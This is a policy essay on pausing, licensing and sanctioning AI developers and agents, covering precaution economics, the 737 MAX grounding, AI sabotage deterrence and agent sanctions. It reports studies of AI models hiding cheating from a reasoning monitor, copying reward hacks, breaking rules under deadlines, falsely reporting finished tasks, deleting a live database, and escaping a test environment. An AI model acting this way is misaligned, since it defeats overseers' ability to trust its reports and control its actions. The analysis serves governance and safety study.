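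About 99 percent of models that fail the first test are safe, as are 85 percent of those that fail both, so critics of precaution are right that such a system would mostly stop harmless products. Whether it is still worth having depends on its total costs and benefits. If the regulator tests 40 models a year, it will stop about two safe ones for a month, at a cost of $2 billion. About once in ten years it will permanently ban a safe model, at an average cost of $10 billion a year. The system prevents about $18 billion a year in expected harm.

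Most of the cost comes from the rare wrongful ban. Requiring a third independent test before any ban would cut that cost to about $0.5 billion a year and give up only about $0.9 billion of protection. The regulator should therefore impose short stops readily but be very cautious about making them permanent.

The estimate of *p* is the weak point, because an official who is allowed to assume any small probability of a trillion-dollar loss can justify stopping anything. Requiring specific evidence, such as a failed test, limits that power.

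### What is it worth to wait?

The formula treats the decision as final, but an authority can often delay it and learn more first. *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) studies this problem for natural areas. A landowner who preserves an old forest this year can still clear it next year, but can't get it back after clearing it. Economists call the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible decision its quasi-option value.

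Publishing a model's weights is the clearest case in AI, because a developer that keeps them private can still publish them later. Suppose publication would bring $12 billion in benefits if the model is harmless and a net loss of $100 billion if it is dangerous, and that there is a 10 percent chance it is dangerous. Publishing now is worth

0.9 × $12 billion − 0.1 × $100 billion = $0.8 billion.

Publishing now has an expected value of $0.8 billion and never publishing is worth nothing, so under an ordinary cost-benefit analysis the developer should publish. Suppose that a year of testing would reveal whether the model is dangerous, but the delay would reduce the benefits to $10 billion. The developer would publish only a harmless model, and there is a 90% chance that the model is harmless, so waiting is worth 0.9 × $10 billion, or $9 billion. The quasi-option value is the value of waiting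 minus the value of the better immediate choice, or $9 billion − $0.8 billion = $8.2 billion.

The same calculation counts against a permanent ban because a ban, unlike waiting, gives up the chance to publish a model that proves harmless. But waiting is worth something only if someone uses the time to learn. If the year of testing revealed nothing, publication would then be worth minus $1 billion, so the developer would keep the weights private and society would lose the $0.8 billion it could have had at the start. The OECD's *Quasi-option value* states that if the ignorance can't be resolved, "there is nothing to be gained by delay".

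The OECD chapter also warns against expecting too much from quasi-option value. In a study of Costa Rican forests, it justified more conservation but mattered much less than estimating the forest's ordinary values correctly. For AI, the estimate of how much harm a model could do will probably matter more than any adjustment for the value of waiting.

A developer can learn about a model's weaknesses by offering the model through its own servers before publishing the weights. Thousands of users will look for weaknesses, and the developer can withdraw the model if they find a serious one. This trial will miss some dangers, because people who have the weights can retrain the model to remove its safeguards. The developer should therefore also remove the safeguards itself and test that version.

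The calculation should count only the harm that publication adds. If an equally capable model is already available to download, keeping another one private prevents little. An American court faced this problem in 1979, when it barred the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article about how a hydrogen bomb works. The judge reasoned that contributing to nuclear war by mistakenly allowing publication would be a worse outcome than mistakenly limiting free speech. Six months later a newspaper printed similar information, and the government dropped the case. A developer barred from publishing its model's weights would probably raise the same free speech objection, and the court order would lose its purpose just as quickly if someone else published an equivalent model.

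### When delay is irreversible too

The law professor Cass Sunstein accepts that waiting has value but rejects the idea that precaution always favours it. In *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, Sunstein (2008) observed that every loss is irreversible in one sense, because time runs in only one direction. If the government delays an oil project in Alaska for five years, nobody can go back and use the oil in those years. Similarly, if a medical discovery comes a year late, the deaths of patients in the meantime are as irreversible as deaths in an epidemic.

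A rule against every irreversible risk would forbid both releasing a model and delaying it, since either can carry such a risk. Sunstein concluded in *Paralyzing Principle* that taking precautions against every risk rules out every option, including inaction.

Suppose a new model would speed up medical research enough to save 3,000 lives a year, but has a 1 in 10,000 chance of helping someone cause an epidemic that kills 10 million people. The expected death toll from the epidemic is 1,000. Delaying the model's release by a month means 250 more deaths from disease, so the delay is worthwhile if tests in that month would remove more than a quarter of the epidemic risk. A delay of more than four months means over 1,000 more deaths from disease, so it would be a mistake even if it removed the whole epidemic risk.

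*Irreparability as Irreversibility* (Sunstein, 2018) describes precaution as paying a premium to freeze the present situation while new information arrives. That premium, which includes the benefits people lose while they wait, can be too high, but Sunstein doesn't conclude that regulators should ignore irreversibility.

Sunstein also uses "irreversible harm" in a second sense, to mean the loss of something different in kind from anything money could replace, such as a species. Sunstein thinks such a loss is not infinitely bad, but that a sum of money describes it poorly. The trillion-dollar figures used here are similarly poor descriptions of millions of deaths or a permanent loss of human control. They still help to compare one decision to stop a developer with another, though a legislature might reasonably give such harms more weight than their dollar value suggests.

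### The grounding of the Boeing 737 MAX

Aviation shows how a temporary exclusion can begin and end. On 29 October 2018 a Lion Air Boeing 737 MAX crashed off Indonesia, killing all 189 people on board. A faulty sensor had caused new software to push the aircraft's nose down repeatedly. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) warned pilots but let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on a repair. In December the FAA estimated that, without a repair, the fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime.

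The next MAX crash, in Ethiopia on 10 March 2019, killed 157 people. China grounded the aircraft the next day, European regulators on 12 March, and the FAA on 13 March.

The FAA set no end date for the grounding but required specific repairs. Boeing had to alter some wiring and change the software so that it compared two sensors and could no longer override the pilots repeatedly. Pilots had to train for the failure in a simulator. In August 2020 the FAA published its proposed requirements for public comment. It lifted the grounding on 18 November 2020, after 20 months, but each aircraft still needed the repairs before it could carry passengers. The FAA also took back the final inspection of each new MAX, which it had let Boeing do.

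Other countries decided for themselves when the aircraft could fly again. European regulators cleared it in January 2021, while Chinese airlines didn't resume passenger flights with it until January 2023. When several authorities impose an exclusion, it is harder for one government to end it too soon.

The FAA should have grounded the Boeing 737 MAX after the Lion Air crash. It knew what had gone wrong and expected more crashes, but it only issued a warning, and it didn't ground the plane until after a second crash. For an AI harm that can happen only once, the trigger for stopping a developer has to be a near miss.

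Even if nobody has copied a model, ending a stop is harder than ending the grounding of the Boeing 737 MAX. Boeing's engineers knew what had caused the crashes and could show that they had fixed it. If a model has deceived its testers, it may be impossible to show that retraining removed the deception rather than taught the model to hide it better. The developer may therefore never meet the conditions for ending the stop.

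### Limits on the power to stop

Some limits follow from the costs above. A law that gives an agency the power to stop a developer could include these rules:

- The agency publishes in advance which test results or events lead to a stop, and gives the developer its evidence in writing. Secret evidence could stay secret from the public, but not from the judge.
- The first suspension lasts no more than 30 days, because a short stop needs much less evidence than a long one.
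- The agency can renew it only if it has new results, or a test under way that could change the decision. Waiting without learning is worth nothing.
- A judge reviews the order within a week, and the model stays off until then. At $1 billion a month, a week costs about $233 million, which is a small price if the disaster would cost $1 trillion.
- If vetted users can safely keep access, the order lets them.
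- A permanent ban needs a full hearing and several independent tests.

The agency also needs enough staff to finish testing in time. The Brennan Center notes that the June order allows 30 days, down from 90 in a draft, and that one of the three agencies responsible for the tests has lost a third of its staff. It is unclear what happens if the 30 days end before the tests are finished. A suspension that ends automatically protects developers from a slow agency, but it also lets a dangerous model through if the agency has too few staff to finish testing it.

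Political misuse of this power is the most serious objection, because events in 2026 show how it could happen. In February the Defense Department labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk after the company refused to drop restrictions on using its models for domestic mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. A federal judge found the label an unconstitutional abuse of power. When the Commerce Department restricted Fable four months later, some people wondered whether the dispute had played a part, which the administration's allies denied. The Center for American Progress accepts that the restriction may have been legitimate, but warns that a president could secretly give one political party early access to a new model, or hold back one company's model while approving a rival's.

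Secrecy makes such suspicions impossible to settle. Conner (2026) reports in *The Many Open Questions* that by October the government still hadn't published its review framework, so outsiders didn't know which models it covered. According to an article in Just Security, a mandatory permit scheme would need statutory authority, and courts would quickly block one without it. But a developer can avoid a court fight by agreeing to a request, and then no judge examines the government's reasons. The Center for American Progress proposes that Congress create a temporary power to restrict models, with compulsory disclosure, access to the courts and possibly a congressional override. That is better than leaving the power informal, since the government has already shown that it can stop a model without such a law.

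Licensing can also shield existing licence holders from competition. If approval costs $50 million, a developer with $50 billion in revenue pays a thousandth of its revenue, while a start-up that has raised $40 million can't apply. Curl and Rozenshtein explain that several developers can improve safety, because one may notice a problem that another has missed, and a single failure matters less. But more developers are harder to supervise and may neglect safety to compete. The government could reduce large companies' advantage by paying for the tests required for approval and requiring approval only for models with dangerous abilities.

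Some critics doubt that restricting models prevents much harm. An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute argues that harm comes from the way a model interacts with people and institutions, so authorities should look for the best place to intervene instead of concentrating on the model. This advice makes sense for the essay's main example, sexual abuse using AI-generated images. It is less convincing for a model that could help someone make a pathogen, because laboratories and hospitals would have to stop every attempt, although better defences would still reduce the harm. Curl and Rozenshtein recommend improving defences where possible but accept that restriction is the only workable method for some dangers, such as nuclear weapons.

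A permanent ban might also make a company move abroad, though a 30-day stop is unlikely to. A foreign rival may also build the same model anyway. If there is an 80 percent chance that a rival will release an equally dangerous model, a ban at home prevents only a fifth of the expected harm. The threshold for a permanent ban against the trillion-dollar disaster then rises from 9 to 33 percent. A ban could still give time to prepare defences, but a government would have to influence other countries too to prevent the disaster.

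### Stopping another country

No court can order a major power to close a data centre. States do deal with one another repeatedly in other matters, however, and those dealings can give them leverage over an act that happens only once. Suppose a country gains $50 billion a year from trade with its rivals and gives each year nine-tenths the weight of the one before. If a dangerous training run would cost it all that trade from next year on, it would lose

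$50 billion × 0.9/(1 − 0.9) = $450 billion.

The threat of losing trade should deter a government from a training run that it values less than the trade. But a government that expects AI to make it the dominant power may value the run far more, or may expect never to need the trade again. Cutting off trade also hurts the countries that do it, so they may not carry out the threat.

Economic sanctions have had limited success. In *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered* (2007), Hufbauer, Schott and colleagues judged that sanctions had at least partly succeeded in about a third of 204 cases, and in about half of those with modest aims. The political scientist Robert Pape argued that such estimates were far too high. Asking a country to give up a chance at dominance would be an ambitious aim.

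In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that the threat of having its project disabled would deter any state from making a bid for dominance through AI. Rival states would carry out the threat because they would fear for their survival. They could begin with spying and covert sabotage of training runs, then move to open cyberattacks on data centres or their power supply, and finally to physical attacks. Hendrycks and colleagues call this form of deterrence Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

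Sabotage differs from nuclear deterrence, which threatens to punish an attack after it happens, because it would stop the AI project before it succeeded. This makes sabotage a form of exclusion, so it doesn't depend on anyone being able to retaliate after losing.

Attacking a rival's AI project to stop it depends on knowing what the rival is doing. A missile launch is easy to detect, but a decisive advance in AI might come from a better algorithm inside an ordinary-looking data centre. Suppose a country makes a real bid for dominance in 1 percent of years, and its rival's spies detect 90 percent of real bids but raise a false alarm in 2 percent of the other years. Only about 31 percent of the alarms would be real. If the rival attacked after every alarm, more than two-thirds of the attacks would hit a project that posed no such threat, and any of them could start a war.

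The threat of sabotage also encourages states to hide their data centres, spread them out or put them underground, which makes detection harder. And if the developer has kept copies of its work elsewhere, sabotage may only delay the project. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend that states make the steps of escalation clear in advance, build data centres far from cities and allow some form of inspection. These measures would lower the risk of war, but states that trusted each other enough to adopt them might be able to agree on a treaty instead.

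Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns against building superintelligent AI, proposed such a treaty in November 2025. It would ban the largest training runs and require monitoring of large groups of AI chips. If a country broke the rules, the others could respond with measures ranging from trade restrictions to disabling the facility involved. Graduated responses are useful when evidence is uncertain, because states can demand an inspection on a suspicion too weak to justify an attack.

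Enforcement has to take less time than the violation. The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran limited uranium and centrifuges in order to keep Iran at least a year away from having enough material for a bomb. The procedure for restoring United Nations sanctions took about two months, and no permanent member of the Security Council could veto their return. But states must also be willing to use the procedure in time. Britain, France and Germany didn't trigger it until August 2025, years after Iran began exceeding the limits.

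A similar timetable could work for a training run that lasts four months, if inspectors notice it in the first few weeks. It would be too slow to stop a developer from publishing weights, which may take less than a day. To prevent that, each state would have to control its own developers beforehand, and the treaty's role would be limited to checking that the state had the laws and inspectors to do so.

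## Can an AI agent itself be sanctioned?

Sanctions for AI harms usually fall on companies, managers or states. But an AI agent, meaning a model that plans and carries out tasks with little supervision, can break a rule without its operator knowing. Agents now trade, edit shared databases and write software alongside other agents. In one simulation, pricing agents learned to charge more than the competitive price without communicating. Nobody can review every choice thousands of agents make, so some researchers want to discipline agents much as the villages Ostrom studied disciplined their members, starting with warnings and using exclusion as a last resort.

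### Two proposed schemes

*Deliberative Curation* (Johnson, 2026) sets out rules for a knowledge base that AI agents write and check together. An agent that breaks the rules first receives a warning. If it continues, the system limits how often it can contribute, then suspends some of its privileges, and finally bans it. Coordinated manipulation counts more heavily against an agent than a bad contribution does. At the higher steps, the system also notifies the agent's operator, who can pause the agent and repair it.

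Johnson treats a malfunction differently from an attack. If an agent's errors look random, such as duplicate submissions or broken formatting, the system quarantines the agent. Its votes then count for less and its contributions wait in a slow queue, but it doesn't move up the ladder of sanctions. An agent that is still broken when the quarantine ends faces the ordinary sanctions.

Johnson tested the design on 100 simulated agents over 500 rounds. With a moderate number of hostile agents, 82.6 percent of the entries the system accepted were good, compared with 79.1 percent under a simple majority vote. Removing the sanctions left every result unchanged, because no agent committed enough violations to trigger them. However, the paper's tables show 3 to 7 percent of honest or broken agents receiving sanctions, which is hard to reconcile with that explanation. Hiding reviewers' votes until everyone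 had voted was the most useful feature.

*Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) proposes three kinds of sanction for agents that collude, based on the penalties that governments use against cartels.

| Sanction | What it changes | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| **Reward** | The score from which the agent learns | A penalty that also covers the recent steps leading to the collusion |
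| **Capability** | What the agent can do | Loss of a communication channel, shared memory or a software tool |
| **Participation** | With whom the agent can deal | Fewer trading partners and closer scrutiny, then temporary removal, then a permanent ban |

Each kind of sanction can become harsher after repeated violations or as the evidence grows stronger. The test result Idowu and colleagues report concerns rewards, but a 2024 study by Chica and colleagues tested penalties. Pricing agents that learned by trial and error paid a penalty whenever they charged more than the market average. Collusion fell sharply as the penalty rose and almost disappeared when it was large.

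Those agents could collude, pay and adjust over many rounds. A developer can let an agent learn this way in a simulation, where mistakes hurt nobody, but can't let it learn from wiping a hospital's real records. Training penalties can also teach a model to hide its cheating. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) describes an earlier experiment in which a monitor penalised models whose written reasoning revealed cheating. Under strong training pressure, the models kept cheating but left it out of their reasoning.

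### Deterrence and containment

A ban can deter an agent or contain it. It deters only if the agent anticipates the ban and the ban would set back the agent's goals. Containment requires neither condition, because an agent without access to a payment system can't send money. Johnson wants sanctions to do both, with containment for agents that don't respond to threats.

| Feature of the agent | Why deterrence weakens | How to contain the agent |
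|---|---|---|
| **It keeps no memory** | It learns nothing from an earlier penalty | The system enforces the restriction itself |
| **It owns nothing** | A fine takes nothing from it | The operator or platform cuts its budget and tools |
| **It can be copied** | Other copies can pursue the same goal | The platform suspends every copy of that version |
| **It can return under a new identity** | A ban costs only the price of a new account | The platform ties each account to a verified operator |

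What an agent remembers depends on how its operator sets it up. Some agents keep notes between tasks, but an agent that can edit its notes can also delete a warning, so the platform has to keep the record of sanctions.

When an AI agent can be copied, it is unclear which copy to punish. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, compare the problem to identical twins. If each twin cares only about herself, punishing the wrong one deters nobody. If both are happy as long as either succeeds, the law has to punish both, because punishing one leaves the other free to succeed. Copies of an agent may have either kind of motive, and an outsider may not know which.

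Containment also has to cover every copy of the faulty version. Suppose 1,000 copies of an agent each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of wiping a database on a given day. The expected number of wiped databases is one a day, and suspending only the copy that caused the latest loss reduces it to 0.999. The authority should suspend the whole version until someone has found the fault. But Idowu and colleagues warn that a developer could change a sanctioned "Model A" by 1 percent and bring it back as "Model A.1" with a clean record. If the restriction stayed in place until the new version passed the test that the old one failed, the authority would not have to decide whether the two are the same agent.

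### Why repeated dealings can amount to one-off encounters

If an agent's goal ends with its current task, its discount factor, the weight it gives to the next round, is zero. A platform then can't influence the agent by threatening to penalize it in the next round, even if it has dealt with the same agent thousands of times.

A ban does threaten the operator's future earnings, unless the operator can cheaply open a new account. Suppose an operator's agent can gain $500 by cheating a customer, and the platform catches one cheat in five and bans every agent it catches. If a new account costs $10, the expected penalty is $2. If the operator must also post a $5,000 deposit, which the platform keeps after a violation, the expected penalty rises to $1,002, more than the $500 gain from cheating.

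An agent can still respond to a penalty it learns about during the task. In *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026) had twelve models buy office supplies under a rule that required certified suppliers. The cheapest certified supplier charged $2,400 more than the cheapest uncertified one. When the instructions stated only the requirement, Google's Gemini 3 Flash obeyed every time. When the instructions also described an unlikely audit and a $2,400 fine, it obeyed 34 percent of the time. With a likely audit and a $7,200 fine, it again obeyed every time.

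The deterrence condition predicts this result for someone who treats a fine as a price, because the small expected fine was less than the saving and the large one was more. Five of the twelve models obeyed every time even with the small fine, so not all agents make this calculation. When the rule was worded as a neutral statement and the fine was small, news that another company had been fined raised the compliance rate of xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast from 8 to 92 percent.

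Threats may still fail under pressure. When the wording and the small fine stayed the same, an urgent deadline cut compliance to 9 percent or less in all twelve models. Okamoto and colleagues therefore recommend checking each transaction and sending rushed requests to a person.

### Punishing agents and blocking them

In *Guardrails Between Agents*, Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin (2026) compared punishment directly with prevention. They put ten agents, all running a Grok model, in a simulated town where they could punch, threaten or rob one another and burn buildings. Under two of the rules, agents could report a crime, and a proven report led to a sanction. Under another, the system blocked the crime before it took effect. The table shows totals from five runs under each rule.

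| Rule | Crimes | Crimes by agents other than the worst offender |
|---|---|---|
| **No enforcement** | 191 | 39 |
| **Sanctions, with proof uncertain** | 267 | 18 |
| **Sanctions, with every valid report proven** | 260 | 9 |
| **Crimes refused in advance** | 0 | 0 |

Sanctions may have deterred the other agents, but they didn't stop the worst offender, an agent called Anchor. In a later study that made reporting easier, one agent received 54 of the 57 sanctions. After a sanction, the same agent typically committed its next crime one hour of game time later. Offenders also attacked agents that had reported them.

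Anchor had instructions to "manufacture productive conflict", so a sanction did little to frustrate its goal. The experiment used one type of model, and few victims reported crimes in the study shown in the table. Hyland-Wood and colleagues also helped design the system they were testing, although they registered their plans in advance. The last row shows zero crimes because the software made them impossible. This illustrates the advantage of containment, which worked on the agent that punishment couldn't change.

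*MemeEconomy* (2026) reports a similar failure among agents competing for approval on a simulated social platform. They chose harmful content 63.3 percent of the time after the platform removed one of their posts, compared with 34.5 percent after a round without a removal. The agents most inclined to post harmful content also had the most posts removed, so this difference doesn't show that removals made agents more likely to choose harmful content.

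### Cheating spreads even after a rejection

Punishing one offender is supposed to teach others that the conduct is unacceptable. Vaid tested something close to this in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. Each agent received a programming problem in which one test contained a wrong answer, so every correct program failed it. The instructions prohibited cheating on the tests and required agents to report a task they couldn't complete. An agent cheated if it wrote code to produce the test's wrong answer.

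Most of the experiments used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. When its agents worked alone, 7 percent cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared record of their teammates' code. Of the agents that saw a teammate's cheat that the system had marked as accepted, 94 percent cheated, compared with 4 percent of those that saw only honest work. The result varied by model, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated. It reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat.

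Rejecting a cheat did little to stop other agents from cheating. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them (34 percent) cheated too. Some might have cheated anyway, since 33 percent of agents in new teams did so before seeing anyone else's work. In another experiment, telling agents in a note that an audit had reversed the cheat's acceptance and penalised the cheater reduced copying only from 96 to 68 percent.

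One explanation is that other agents can still learn from a rejected cheat how to pass the test. In a village, by contrast, fining a wood thief doesn't usually teach the neighbours a new way to steal. Vaid suggests testing whether deleting rejected cheats from the shared record would stop the spread. A warning from an honest teammate reduced cheating, but much more if it came before the system had accepted the cheat. After a warning, 20 percent of agents cheated when the record didn't mark the cheat as accepted, compared with 82 percent when it did.

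Forgetting can help contain an agent's bad conduct. Among agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70 percent cheated on a second problem in the same conversation, compared with 32 percent of those whose first record had been empty. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the cheating rate fell from 70 to 39 percent. Restarting an agent is therefore an easy response, although it can't undo what the agent has already done.

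These experiments all involved programming, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of them. The cheats also did no lasting damage. If the copied act were emptying a bank account, rejecting it afterwards would be too late to help the first victim and might not protect the second.

### Safeguards for a single irreversible action

In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) gave agents email accounts, file storage and control of their own virtual computers, then had twenty researchers try to mislead them for two weeks. One agent disabled its entire email program to keep a secret because it had no tool for deleting an email. In several cases, agents reported finishing tasks that they hadn't finished. Arbel and colleagues cite a 2025 case in which a coding agent deleted a company's live database despite an instruction to freeze all changes, then wrongly said the data was unrecoverable.

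A warning after such an action is of little use. Several safeguards can work the first time.

If an action requires permission beforehand, the system that holds the data or money blocks it until an authorised person approves it. Suppose a deletion has a 1 in 10,000 chance of destroying data worth $200,000, an expected loss of $20. A reviewer who catches nine mistakes in ten saves an average of $18 per deletion, so a check that costs $5 is worthwhile. If the data were worth $2,000, the check would save only 18 cents. People should therefore review the actions that could do the most damage, so that they don't spend their time approving trivial ones.

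The agent's operator shouldn't control the only gate. In the simulated town, Hyland-Wood and colleagues also let one organisation run the enforcement system dishonestly. The organisation let through 71 crimes by its own agents and upheld all 55 false reports it made against innocent agents.

A company can keep deleted files for 30 days and hold large payments for 24 hours, so that these actions can be undone during that time. Someone has to check what the agent did before the delay ends, and should look at the files or the account instead of relying on the agent's report.

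A spending limit should apply to the operator as well as to each agent. If each agent can spend $1,000 a day, an operator with 500 copies can lose $500,000 in a day.

*A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets et al., 2025) suggests requiring an AI agent to have registered capital or insurance to cover the damage it might cause. The model is the Roman *peculium*, a separate fund that a slave owner could give a slave for doing business. The owner's liability stopped at the value of the fund, but the law shouldn't copy that cap for dangerous actions. If an operator could lose no more than a $10,000 deposit, it would have little reason to prevent a $1 million loss.

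Liability can be placed on the agent's operator, which remembers earlier penalties, owns assets and can't copy itself to escape a court. Graduated sanctions for small violations can therefore work on the operator even when they don't work on the agent. This requires a secure record of which person or company is behind each important action. If the model was defective, its developer should share the liability, since the operator may have had no way to know about the defect.

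None of these safeguards helps if an agent bypasses the system that enforces them, as OpenAI's agents did when they escaped their test environment and attacked Hugging Face.

### Should an agent have assets of its own?

*How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (Alexander, Simon and Pinard, 2025) finds that the law treats AI systems as objects wherever it has settled the question. When an object causes harm, courts normally look for a responsible person or company. Some scholars would instead let an agent own property, so that a court could take that property away. They don't have to believe the agent is conscious, since companies can already own property and be sued.

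Arbel and colleagues propose an "algorithmic corporation", or A-corp, which people would own and AI agents would run. It could hold money, sign contracts and be sued in its own name. Each official action would need a digital certificate, which would let a court trace the action to the A-corp and its owners. Because the agents in charge would need the A-corp's money and computing power to pursue their goals, they would have a reason to obey the law and to keep control away from agents with other goals. Badly run A-corps would lose their resources and disappear.

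The main argument for sanctioning an agent itself is that punishing people doesn't always reach whoever can prevent the harm. If a shop assistant attacks a customer, the law can punish the assistant as well as the shop, because the shop may have had no way to foresee the attack. An agent's owner may also be abroad, bankrupt or dead. Leibo and colleagues imagine an agent that earns enough to pay for its own servers and keeps running for years after its owner dies. They compare the agent to a ship, which a court can seize when the owner is out of reach.

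Ship seizure is a weaker precedent for treating an AI agent as a legal person than it looks. Alexander and colleagues explain that courts seize a ship to reach the property of owners who are absent or unknown, and don't treat the ship as a person. A legislature could similarly let courts freeze an agent's accounts and shut down its servers without giving the agent any rights.

Separate assets also bring back the judgment-proof problem, because a court can't take more than the A-corp owns. If the law shielded its owners, they could put their riskiest agents into A-corps with almost no money. Giving the agent more assets would strengthen the threat of losing them, but would also give it more money and computing power to misuse. An agent that expected one act to put it beyond human control would have no reason to fear a court taking its money.

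Personhood could therefore help with ordinary contracts and small, repeated harms, especially if the owners remained liable, but it adds little protection against a single catastrophe. A simpler rule could cover agents that outlive their owners. An agent's permission to operate would expire every few months unless a living person or solvent company renewed it, and hosting companies would have to switch off any agent whose permission had lapsed.
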